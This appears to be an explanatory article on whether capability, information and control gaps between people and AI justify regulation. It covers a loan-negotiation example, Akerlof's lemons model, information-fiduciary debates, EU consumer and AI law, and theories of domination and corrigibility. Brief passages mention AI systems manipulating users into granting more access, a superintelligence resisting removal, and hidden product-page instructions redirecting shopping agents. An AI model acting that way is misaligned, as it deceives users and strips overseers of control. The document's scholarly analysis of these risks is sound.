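# Power and information asymmetry between people and AI systems as a ground for regulating AI

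## What asymmetry between people and AI means

In debates about regulating artificial intelligence, "asymmetry" means a gap between people and AI systems in what each side can do, what each side knows, or how far each side can direct the other. Economists and lawyers have long studied such gaps between human beings, for instance between a used-car dealer and a customer or between a company's managers and its shareholders, and much consumer, professional and company law exists to protect the weaker side. AI systems now negotiate, advise and make decisions in some of the same settings. Some analysts hold that the resulting gaps are themselves a reason to restrict how companies build or use AI, while others think the gaps are the wrong thing to focus on.

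### Three gaps in one loan

Capability asymmetry is a gap between what an AI system can do and what a given person or institution can do. Information asymmetry is a gap in what two parties know about the facts, about themselves or about each other. Control asymmetry is a gap in how well two parties can direct, correct or stop each other.

Suppose a woman applies online for a $10,000 loan, and the lender's AI system negotiates the terms with her by chat. The lender has instructed the system to open at 14 percent interest, to accept no less than 9 percent, and to mention a cheaper repayment plan only if she asks about it. The system can instantly price any counter-offer and fit its wording to her last reply, and she can do neither (capability). It uses her bank records and the lender's 9 percent minimum, while she cannot see its instructions and does not know that a minimum exists (information).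 If the system turns her down, she cannot appeal to anyone at the lender (control). *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI systems as actors in social life, lists credit scoring among the areas where they already structure people's choices and determine outcomes.

Each of the three gaps can narrow without the others. If a lender published its instructions, it would close much of the information gap, but the borrower would still have nobody to appeal to. Letting her appeal to a loan officer would narrow the control gap, but the system would bargain as well as before. The information gap can also run both ways, since the borrower may know that her employer is about to close when the lender does not. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of delegation to AI systems, includes this two-way gap in its model, in which the person in charge sees the system only through the records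 it leaves and so can govern only what those records capture.

### Who is on each side

Each of these gaps is between two parties, so a claim about asymmetry is incomplete unless it names both. At least four pairs appear in the literature, and writers switch between them without saying so.

The example of the borrower and the negotiating system shows an asymmetry between a user and a system. The asymmetry between the public and a company is different, because many of the people an AI product affects never use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) describes this case with the legal scholar Peter Huber's term "public risk", which means a threat that comes from mass production, spreads widely, and lies largely outside the "direct understanding and control" of the person who bears it. The better-informed party here is a firm, so the gap is a familiar one for lawmakers,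 whatever the technology.

There is also a gap between regulators and developers, and Scherer gives four reasons why it is wide. AI research can be discreet, since it needs little physical infrastructure. It can be discrete, in that people may design a system's components without coordinating. It can be diffuse, with dozens of contributors each in a different place. It can also be opaque, so that outsiders fail to detect a harmful feature even when they look for one.

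The largest pair is humanity and all AI systems together, and what is true of one user need not be true of that pair. Chess engines could already beat the strongest human players when Scherer wrote, but nobody concluded that people had lost control of anything. Conversely, if the borrower used her own AI system to bargain, she might meet the lender on equal terms, even though people as a whole would have handed another negotiation over to machines.

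### Capability and power

The chess engine also shows why capability, what a system can do, differs from power, what it can bring about given its access, resources and permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the relation schematically:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

The plus signs show that the properties are combined, not summed, and the arrow marks a potential for harm rather than a prediction of it. Two copies of the same model can therefore carry different risks if one is confined to a test environment and the other is connected to tools and customers. In the loan case, a model that signs contracts in the lender's name would have more power over the borrower than the same model drafting suggestions for a loan officer, even though its bargaining skill would be the same.

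*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings offer it. A system may be able to write persuasive email, but it cannot send any without access to a mail server. Permissions further limit what the system may do with the access it has. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for autonomous machines, defines capability in nearly legal terms as belonging to the system, and permission as depending on where the system operates, whom it serves and who watches it. Being fit to run unsupervised in a warehouse therefore does not entitle a robot to the same freedom in a care home.

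Distinguishing capability from power lets regulators choose between limiting what developers build and leaving the model alone but limiting what operators connect it to. The second option seems less burdensome, but it depends on keeping capability and power separate, and a capable system may gain power without anyone deciding that it should. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that even a system that only produces text has influence if people act on its advice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* asks planners to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

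### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists analyse gaps of this kind through the principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things about the work that the principal does not. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed the resulting costs for shareholders and managers in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their account to AI. The costs are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the "residual loss", which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

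The principal's ignorance takes two forms. Before delegating, she cannot fully judge the agent's abilities or character. This is hidden information, and it leads to adverse selection, the tendency to end up with worse agents than one is paying for. After delegating, she sees results but not the conduct that produced them. This is hidden action, and it leads to moral hazard. A lender that buys a negotiating system faces both problems. It cannot tell in advance how the system will treat applicants with irregular incomes, and later it sees the signed contracts but not everything the system told people to get them signed. It could review every conversation, but then it would gain little over employing loan officers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the trade-off as a dial, where giving the system wider authority means less reviewing but more actions that can go wrong.

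The AI literature disagrees about how much of this depends on a conflict of interest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) names two ingredients, private information and misaligned goals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient. That they are not sufficient is textbook economics, since a principal who could see everything could in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent behave. The claim that they are not necessary is more contestable for human agents, but AI gives it some support. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that a human agent typically does harm through disloyalty, whereas an AI agent often does harm through incompetence, when a task falls outside anything in its training. Bonuses and penalties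 do not correct that kind of incompetence.

Kolt also distinguishes gaps in skill from gaps in information, and shows how the first contributes to the second. People often hire an agent because they lack a skill, and without that skill they can't check the agent's work. A company that hires an outside engineer, for example, may be unable to tell whether the engineer met the safety standards. A gap in skill can therefore keep people uninformed even when every record is available.

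The loan example shows a limit of the principal-agent model. The lender is the principal, and the borrower has delegated nothing to the system. A system perfectly loyal to the lender would extract more from her. A different piece of economics is more useful for understanding her position.

### How an information gap spoils a market

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, examined markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). In his model, with values given here in dollars, owners value their used cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly over that range. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so both could gain from a sale. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they must all sell at one price.

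At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars drop out, and the average car is worth $375 to its owner and about $563 to a buyer. At any price *p* in the range, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer. This is always less than *p*, so nobody sells a car.

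Akerlof then compares this with a market in which both sides are equally well or badly informed, and trade recovers. If owners were as ignorant as buyers, the average car would be worth $1,000 to an owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and both would gain from a sale at any price in between. So the gap in knowledge does the damage, not ignorance itself. This matters for AI because developers often cannot predict what their own systems will do. Where the company knows as little as the customer, there may be a serious safety problem, but there is no information asymmetry between them, and ordering the company to share what it knows will achieve little.

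Lending was one of Akerlof's examples, but there the lender was the one who lacked information. Large banks in Indian cities had prime rates of 6 to 10 percent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent. The moneylender knew his borrowers personally, and a middleman who tried to lend at a rate in between would have attracted the ones who did not repay. An AI system that reads a loan applicant's bank records reduces the lender's disadvantage, but it may put the applicant at a new one if she cannot read the system's instructions.

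Used cars do sell, and Akerlof chose them as an example for clarity rather than realism. Guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences all developed to counter doubts about quality. An information gap is therefore a reason to look for a remedy, but the remedy need not come from the state. Akerlof also warned that the private institutions that supply trust tend to be large and can concentrate power themselves.

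### The usual legal remedies

When lawmakers do step in, they mostly reach for four tools.

- Disclosure makes the better-informed party share what it knows. American agency law already requires human agents to pass on material facts that they know or should know. Kolt doubts that the rule transfers easily, since researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows".
- Licensing puts an expert's judgement in place of the customer's, as with doctors and lawyers. It assumes that the expert can see what the customer cannot, which for AI returns the problem to the regulator and the developer.
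- Liability makes the party that caused the harm pay for it, and so gives whoever knows most about a danger a reason to reduce it. Scherer would join this to certification: makers and operators of certified AI systems would face limited liability, and those of uncertified systems strict liability, meaning that they pay whether or not they were careless. He concedes that rules which bite after the event may fail if the harm is a catastrophe.
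- Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone who depends on you. It spares the dependent party from having to foresee every way in which the other might take advantage.

These tools deal mainly with gaps in knowledge and trust. The borrower's inability to appeal is a gap in control, which needs a different remedy, such as a person with the authority to reverse the decision.

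### Reason, trigger or factor

Asymmetry can enter a law in three ways, and objections to one of them often miss the others.

Asymmetry between people and AI can be a reason to regulate. Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* lists "information inadequacies" between the producers and consumers of technology among the grounds for regulation, along with harm to third parties, the protection of rights, and the legitimacy of public decisions. On this ground, a legislature could require every lender to disclose how its system negotiates, and courts would not have to measure how much less a particular borrower knew.

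Asymmetry can instead be the trigger, the measurable fact that brings a duty or restriction into force. A lending statute, for example, might require human review only where a system outperforms the typical customer on some test by a set margin. Somebody would have to run the test, and lenders would have a stake in the result.

An AI system's capability can also be one factor among several. In *ARC*, an operator must produce more evidence the more autonomous the machine is, but the decision also depends on the setting, the people the machine serves and the arrangements for oversight.

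A regulatory scheme can have one fact as its reason and another as its trigger. Scherer argues for regulation partly on the ground that AI creates risks people can neither understand nor control, but the trigger in his proposal is whether an agency has certified the system. The gap between people and AI might be a sound reason to regulate even if it could not be measured, but it would then be useless as a trigger.

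### Five positions

Five positions have formed around these questions.

- Companies that build or run AI systems should owe duties of care and loyalty to the people who depend on them, much as doctors and trustees do.
- AI systems should not hold authority over people once the gap becomes radical, which for Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is the point where overseers can no longer judge a system's conduct well enough for the usual checks to work.
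- Governments should restrain AI now, while people still have leverage, meaning things they can withhold from AI systems or costs they can impose on them.
- Trade with AI systems, and legal rights for them, would protect people better than restraint, because they would give both sides something to lose from conflict.
- The law should regulate people and the uses they make of AI, and leave the size of the gap out of it.

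## The case for duties of care and loyalty on companies

The view that technology companies owe their users professional duties developed in a debate about social media, before chatbots could carry out tasks such as negotiating a loan. Its supporters accept an imbalance between company and user but want to limit how the company can use it. Patients want a doctor who knows more than they do, and the law allows the doctor that advantage but forbids using it against the patient. A duty of care requires the stronger party to act competently and avoid foreseeable harm, and a duty of loyalty forbids it from profiting at the expense of the person relying on it.

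### Harris's comparison with the professions

In June 2019, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who had co-founded the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on persuasive technology (Senate Commerce Committee, *Optimizing for Engagement*, 2019). He argued that platforms present their dealings with users as a contract between equals, although their position is closer to that of a therapist, a lawyer or a priest.

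Part of the advantage Harris described is information. A therapist knows mostly what the patient chooses to disclose, whereas a platform can infer from someone's behaviour that she is lonely or about to start a relationship. The rest is a narrow kind of capability. Harris had been a magician as a child, and a magician can fool an audience by knowing its weaknesses, without being cleverer than it is. So on his account, a system can be dangerous to its users long before it outperforms them in general.

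Senator John Thune asked Tristan Harris in writing whether companies have a responsibility to design for their users' wellbeing. In *Responses to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable John Thune to Tristan Harris*, Harris answered that fiduciary law governs doctors, lawyers and psychotherapists because of the compromising information they hold, and that it should also govern platforms because they hold more of it. This would make the platforms' business of advertising and behaviour modification illegal, he wrote, just as a doctor may not make money by manipulating patients through their known vulnerabilities.

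The weak step is the one from the gap to the duty. Akerlof's used-car dealer also knows far more than the customer, and courts do not ordinarily treat car dealers as fiduciaries. Patients and clients put themselves in the hands of someone who has offered to act for them, and Harris needs users to rely on platforms in a similar way. He also overstated the influence he was describing. He cited YouTube's own figure that recommendations drive 70 percent of its traffic, and concluded that algorithms had taken control of two billion people's thoughts. The figure shows that people often watch what YouTube suggests, which is a much weaker claim. (Researchers have since tested AI persuasion directly in experiments.)

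### Information fiduciaries

*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, argues that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers in the ways that make those professionals fiduciaries. The companies invite people to trust them with personal information, and users come to depend on the service but cannot see what the company does with what it learns. Balkin would therefore impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less demanding ones than a doctor's. A social network could still earn money from data, but it could not act like a con artist, who wins people's trust and then uses what they reveal against them. Balkin's original proposal would mostly have policed the business model that Harris wanted fiduciary law to end.

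A year later, in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, Balkin extended the theory to algorithms, robots and AI agents. Their operators would owe fiduciary duties to clients and end users, and a public duty not to make everyone else bear the harm their systems cause. He compared the public duty to nuisance law, which restrains polluting factories. This duty matters for the loan applicant in the previous section because the system's client is the lender, and a fiduciary duty to the lender would not help her.

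The proposal spread quickly. According to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, a group of Democratic senators introduced a bill that drew on it, and Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the idea in an interview.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, thought this enthusiasm misplaced. Their best-known objection is that directors would have divided loyalties. Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If revenue grows with the time and data that users give up, protecting users costs shareholders money, and directors cannot be wholly loyal to both. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, also found supporters of the idea vague about how to reconcile duties to users with duties to shareholders.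 Khan and Pozen also worried that a fiduciary label might make people complacent about the platforms' market power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law. Companies already obey environmental and employment statutes that cost their shareholders money, and a statute creating duties to users would be another such law. He also intended the duties to apply alongside competition and privacy law, with neither replacing the other. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) supports his position. A summary published under the same title by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020) separates two complaints that critics tend to conflate: that the model is incompatible with Delaware law, and that it conflicts with the firms' powerful self-interest.

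Balkin's reply seems right on the Delaware point, provided that a legislature enacts the duty. It is weaker on self-interest. A doctor who charges fees has some reason to keep patients satisfied, while an advertising platform gets its money from advertisers rather than users. Either the law forbids the payments that create this conflict, as Harris wanted, or it defines disloyalty narrowly enough for the business to continue. Zuckerberg's apparent endorsement suggests that the industry expected the narrow definition.

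### Digital asymmetry

European scholars reached a similar position through consumer law, which applies even when no one has agreed to act on another's behalf. EU law traditionally judges a sales practice by its likely effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and attentive, and gives extra protection to vulnerable groups such as children. *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a report by Natali Helberger and colleagues for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that this distinction fails online, where the seller designs the setting in which people choose, watches how each person responds, and adjusts the setting. The report calls the resulting imbalance digital asymmetry. It argues that every consumer is vulnerable to this imbalance, because the vulnerability comes from how the system works rather than from a defect in the person. More disclosure will not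 cure it, since the seller also controls how and when the information appears.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, describes the same vulnerability as situational, because money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure. A loan applicant who would bargain hard on a weekday morning might accept 14 percent interest late at night, after a letter from her landlord. A system that reads her bank records could learn when to make the offer.

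A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a rule that would treat exploiting digital asymmetry as a breach of "professional diligence", the standard of skill and care that EU law expects of traders. Claimants would then not have to show that they belonged to a vulnerable group.

Others see no need for such a change. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that the average-consumer benchmark needs no fundamental revision, though lawmakers could write recent court rulings on it into the recitals. CIPL (2026), a data protection policy centre, argues that the EU already has a mature framework built on defined categories of vulnerability. If everyone is vulnerable, as the scholars argue, vulnerability no longer helps a court tell an unfair practice from a fair one,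 and the court must rely entirely on the word "exploiting". A good shop assistant also adapts to the customer, so supporters need to explain when adapting becomes exploitation. They cannot define it as any case where the seller knows more, because that would include most commerce.

### What the Digital Fairness Act takes up

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly binding regulation and add rules for digital markets. As of December 2026, it is still a proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council had not yet taken positions, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says that no timeline exists. The rules would apply twelve months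 after the act enters into force.

The draft partly matches the scholars' view. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model, and an annex lists ten designs that are always unfair. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

The draft is more cautious on vulnerability. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new Article 5(3) adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But ordinary tiredness would probably not be grave enough, and digital asymmetry affects people in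 ordinary states. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had called for the definition of the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. The draft keeps the average consumer as the general test, as Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out.

Article 13 would forbid personalised prices that are based on profiling and likely to cause harm, but only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out. A pricing system might learn to charge desperate people more without anyone at the company labelling them as desperate, and it is unclear whether the company would then "know" that they were vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also points out that the article on advertising lacks a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits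 vulnerabilities, which the Commission's preferred option had included.

Addictive design has drawn the most criticism. Traders would have to let people disable features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Yet Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58 percent of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objected in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility back on the user. A duty of loyalty would instead put responsibility on the company, because it chose the feature and profits from it.

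### Imbalance of power in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, refers directly to imbalance of power. It attaches duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight to a list of "high-risk" uses. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use if it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or essential services, and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already listed. Article 7(2)(h) includes imbalance of power among the factors for assessing that threat.

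The list already covers systems that assess creditworthiness. Suppose a bank approves applicants in the usual way, then uses a separate AI system only to bargain over the interest rate. If the Commission considered adding that use to the list, four of the factors would be relevant.

| Factor in Article 7(2) | What the Commission weighs | In the loan negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| (d) Autonomy and override | How far the system acts on its own, and whether a person can override a harmful decision | Stronger case for listing if the system closes contracts itself, weaker if a loan officer approves each one |
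| (g) Dependence on the outcome | Whether people can reasonably opt out | Stronger if all the lenders open to her use such systems |
| (h) Imbalance of power | Whether people are in a weaker position than the deployer, in particular through status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age | Stronger if she needs the money quickly and cannot know the bank's minimum rate |
| (i) Reversibility | How easily someone can correct the outcome | Weaker if she can cancel within a fortnight |

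Point (h) compares the affected person with the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. A bank that knows much more than its applicants would score high on it even if its software were crude, and a deployer on equal terms with the applicant would score low however capable its system. In the terms of the previous section, point (h) concerns the gap between a member of the public and a company rather than between humanity and AI.

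Imbalance is also not decisive on its own. The Act gives the factors no weights or minimum scores, whereas it sets a computing-power threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether other EU law already gives people effective redress. Even a large imbalance cannot make up for the absence of a qualifying harm. Paying two points more in interest is unlikely to count as harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission would need something more, such as evidence that the system gave worse terms to one ethnic group. Point (i) would then be a much weaker defence, because under the Act outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as easily reversible.

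Article 5 goes further and bans some practices outright. A company may not use AI that works through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also may not use AI to exploit vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour even if that was not the objective, but only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This harm requirement leaves out much of what the digital-asymmetry scholars worry about, such as small losses spread over millions of customers. Loneliness also fits the listed vulnerabilities poorly.

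Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Neither change affects the factors in Article 7(2) or the two bans on manipulation and exploitation.

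### Whom an AI agent must serve

An AI agent that shops or signs contracts for someone fits the fiduciary model better than a social network does, because the user has delegated a task to it. Existing law is clearer about whom the agent binds than about whose interests it must favour. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract that binds its user even if no human reviewed it. But the Act treats the software as the user's tool, so the software itself has no duty of loyalty. In August 2026 a US appeals court took a similar view when it vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, explains that the court regarded the user who directs the agent as the one accessing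 Amazon's systems for the purposes of the federal computer-fraud statute.

Ordinary duties of care cover some of this conduct. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act would add something closer to loyalty. On first using an agent, a consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a maximum price), or none. Whatever she chose, if the agent's provider stood to be paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to stop, disclose the conflict and get her confirmation. William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".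 To buy without asking, an agent would therefore need a source of funding other than commissions, such as subscriptions.

The rule still requires less than a human agent owes. It handles conflicts of interest through disclosure and consent, and nothing in the firm's account of it requires the agent to look for the best deal. An agent that earned no commissions could still search carelessly and overpay. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not protect a borrower who used her own agent to negotiate with a lender.

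### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, fit Harris's comparison with a therapist best. Users confide in them, and the company may earn more the longer the conversation lasts. The first American laws on these chatbots deal mainly with deception and suicide risk. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at intervals that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. It also lets injured users sue. Both laws impose duties of care about particular dangers, but as enacted, neither forbids a company to design a companion so that adults become attached to it.

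The Digital Fairness Act would treat simulated relationships that encourage continued use as an addictive feature, so adults would be able to turn them off. A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, covers AI companions used by children.

Lawmakers who wanted to impose a full duty of loyalty on AI companion companies would have to decide whether loyalty means serving what users want or what is good for them. A lonely man may want to talk to his AI companion all evening, and may be worse off for it. Doctors who face this conflict with a patient can turn to professional standards developed over generations. No such standard exists for artificial friendship, and a company that cut conversations short for the user's own good would be exercising another kind of power over him.

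### When the company cannot control the system

A duty on a company governs what the company trains a system to pursue, whose money it takes, and when it releases the product. The duty affects the system's conduct only through those decisions. That may be enough for an advertising platform, where the disloyalty lies in a business model that executives chose. It is less adequate for an agent that misunderstands an instruction, because even a loyal company can release an agent with the kind of incompetence that Kolt describes.

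Several parties may also control a shopping agent. Its provider often builds on another company's model, and a merchant can redirect the agent with instructions hidden on a product page. According to William Fry, the ban on manipulative interfaces does not mention merchants who manipulate the agent instead of the consumer, and the draft leaves national law to determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads its instructions. The draft would, however, let a trader held liable recover money from business partners whose conduct contributed, possibly including suppliers of algorithmic systems.

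Compensation can pass along that chain even if nobody in it could have prevented the harm. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who testified at the same 2019 hearing as Harris, told the senators that people who look inside such programs find "embarrassingly little that we humans can understand". He added, in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *This Is How You're Being Manipulated*, that insisting on explanations would mean giving up some of the systems' power. If he is right, a company might promise loyalty in good faith but be unable to check whether its system behaves accordingly. A legislature could still make the company pay for any harm, or treat releasing a system the company cannot control as a breach of the duty of care. The second rule would go well beyond what the law requires of doctors and lawyers, since it would keep some systems off the market however loyal their makers were. Neither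 rule is much use when someone downloads a freely available model and runs it on their own machine, with no company operating it.

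## The case against giving AI authority over people

Duties of care and loyalty regulate how the stronger party uses its power but leave that power in place. Some political theorists object to the power itself. They argue that if an AI system is so far ahead of people that nobody can properly check what it does, it should not have authority over them, even if it would use that authority well.

Expertise alone does not give someone authority over other people. A forecaster who predicts storms better than anyone else has no right to order people indoors. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". In the loan example, the system acts as an expert if it recommends an interest rate to a loan officer, and as a boss if it sets a rate that nobody at the bank can change.

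### Pettit's three conditions

Most of the argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political theory (with no connection to the American party) in which being free means not living under anyone's uncontrolled power. Its standard modern definition of domination comes from Philip Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere,
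2. it can do so with impunity and at will, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

This definition doesn't require any actual harm or interference. The usual example is a slave-owner who is kind and never gives an order. On the more familiar "negative" view of liberty, a person is free as long as nobody obstructs him, so the enslaved man would count as free. Pettit disagrees, because the owner could change his mind tomorrow and the enslaved man will probably arrange his life around keeping the owner in a good mood.

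Interference can also occur without domination. A man with a drinking problem may be grateful to a friend who locks up the alcohol. Democratic laws interfere with everyone, but citizens have some control over them. Pettit calls this kind of control "antipower", and freedom in his sense depends on it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the definition to a future AI system far more intelligent than people. He argues that it would dominate them even if it were friendly, as many researchers hope to make it. Consulting people before acting would help, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers who fail to persuade people lose their power. Citizens can overthrow a government, but a superintelligent system could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it. Sparrow argues that even if its designers guaranteed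 that it would never want to harm anyone, it would still be able to, so people would depend on its wishes. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and making its idea of human interests permanent would also preserve any mistakes in that idea. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, there is strong reason to halt that research.

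Much of this depends on the assumption that nobody could stop the system. Sparrow takes this assumption from the literature on superintelligence, in which he says it is "an article of faith". Without it, a large gap in capability need not mean domination. A highly capable system might dominate nobody if a court could switch it off at any time, and a crude one might still dominate a loan applicant who had no appeal and no other lender. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, observes that many theorists define domination as unconstrained power but also think of it as a kind of unjust inequality. The choice between these views matters for regulation because, if the wrong lies in the lack of constraint, a capability gap is objectionable only where it stops people from controlling the system.

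### Domination by today's algorithms

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that software already dominates people in Pettit's sense. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browsing window because targeted adverts might otherwise give away the surprise. The man has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he cannot control, even though nobody has obstructed him. Another example is a teenager who adjusts how she treats her friends to rise in Snapchat's friend ranking.

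Hamilton also argues that whole political communities are subject to domination. Before an important election in Turkey, X censored some content at the demand of the country's leaders. When a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton writes that a private company thereby removed a potential candidate from a ballot, even though the decision may seem reasonable.

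He gives two answers to the objection that people can simply leave these platforms. Avoiding data collection altogether would mean giving up most of the internet, often including the tools people need for work. Other users' feeds also influence which politicians and laws govern everyone, including those who leave.

The ring example is weak by Pettit's own standard, under which interference is unjust only when it is a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen someone's choices. An advertiser who shows rings to a likely buyer is not trying to spoil a proposal. The political examples are stronger, but the power in them belongs to executives, so these examples support controls on the people who own AI more than limits on AI authority. Hamilton acknowledges research that dispels some of the fears about social media algorithms, but replies that the capacity to influence people is enough for domination.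 That capacity also needs evidence, because if feeds have little effect on what people believe, whoever controls them has little power over belief.

Hamilton does not want to stop AI development. He would give users explanations of algorithms' recommendations and easier ways to override them. He also calls for supranational institutions, modeled on the EU, that could hold multinational companies to account.

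### Rost's six tests

A state or group of states could in principle regulate the companies in Hamilton's examples. Rost, by contrast, considers a system that its overseers might be unable to judge at all, though he does not argue for a ban on developing such systems. His paper is a single-author preprint about authority that people delegate to AI.

Rost imagines a superintelligent system with one defined public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits the role, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and they must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. These favourable conditions let him ask which problems would come from the capability gap itself rather than from bad intentions.

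He then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research, trying each on a human institution first. He treats every test as necessary but admits that no real institution passes all of them perfectly.

| Test | What it requires | Human institution | Problem if nobody can judge the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing | Nobody can follow the reasons |
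| Accountability | The institution explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Overseers cannot tell good explanations from bad ones |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators and later emergency powers | It must accept limits that it could overcome |
| Non-domination | People can contest and override its decisions | European Commission | The right to override exists on paper only |
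| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | The EU's "yellow card" for national parliaments | It can claim to do better almost everywhere |
| Resilience | Other institutions survive its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system |

Courts already show some of the strain that AI puts on human institutions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, provided that they were warned about its secrecy and limitations and did not let the score determine the sentence. That compromise works as long as judges can form their own opinion of the defendant.

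Rost uses Roman dictators as an example of corrigibility. The Senate could grant one man full authority for up to six months to deal with an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success partly to Roman society, which expected the dictator to step down and could punish him for refusing. Such pressure might not work on a superintelligent system. The system might accept correction because it had the right values, but someone would first have to solve the problem of giving it those values. Engineers might build constraints that no system could escape, though nobody has demonstrated any for systems that capable. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a system might choose to accept correction to keep people's trust.

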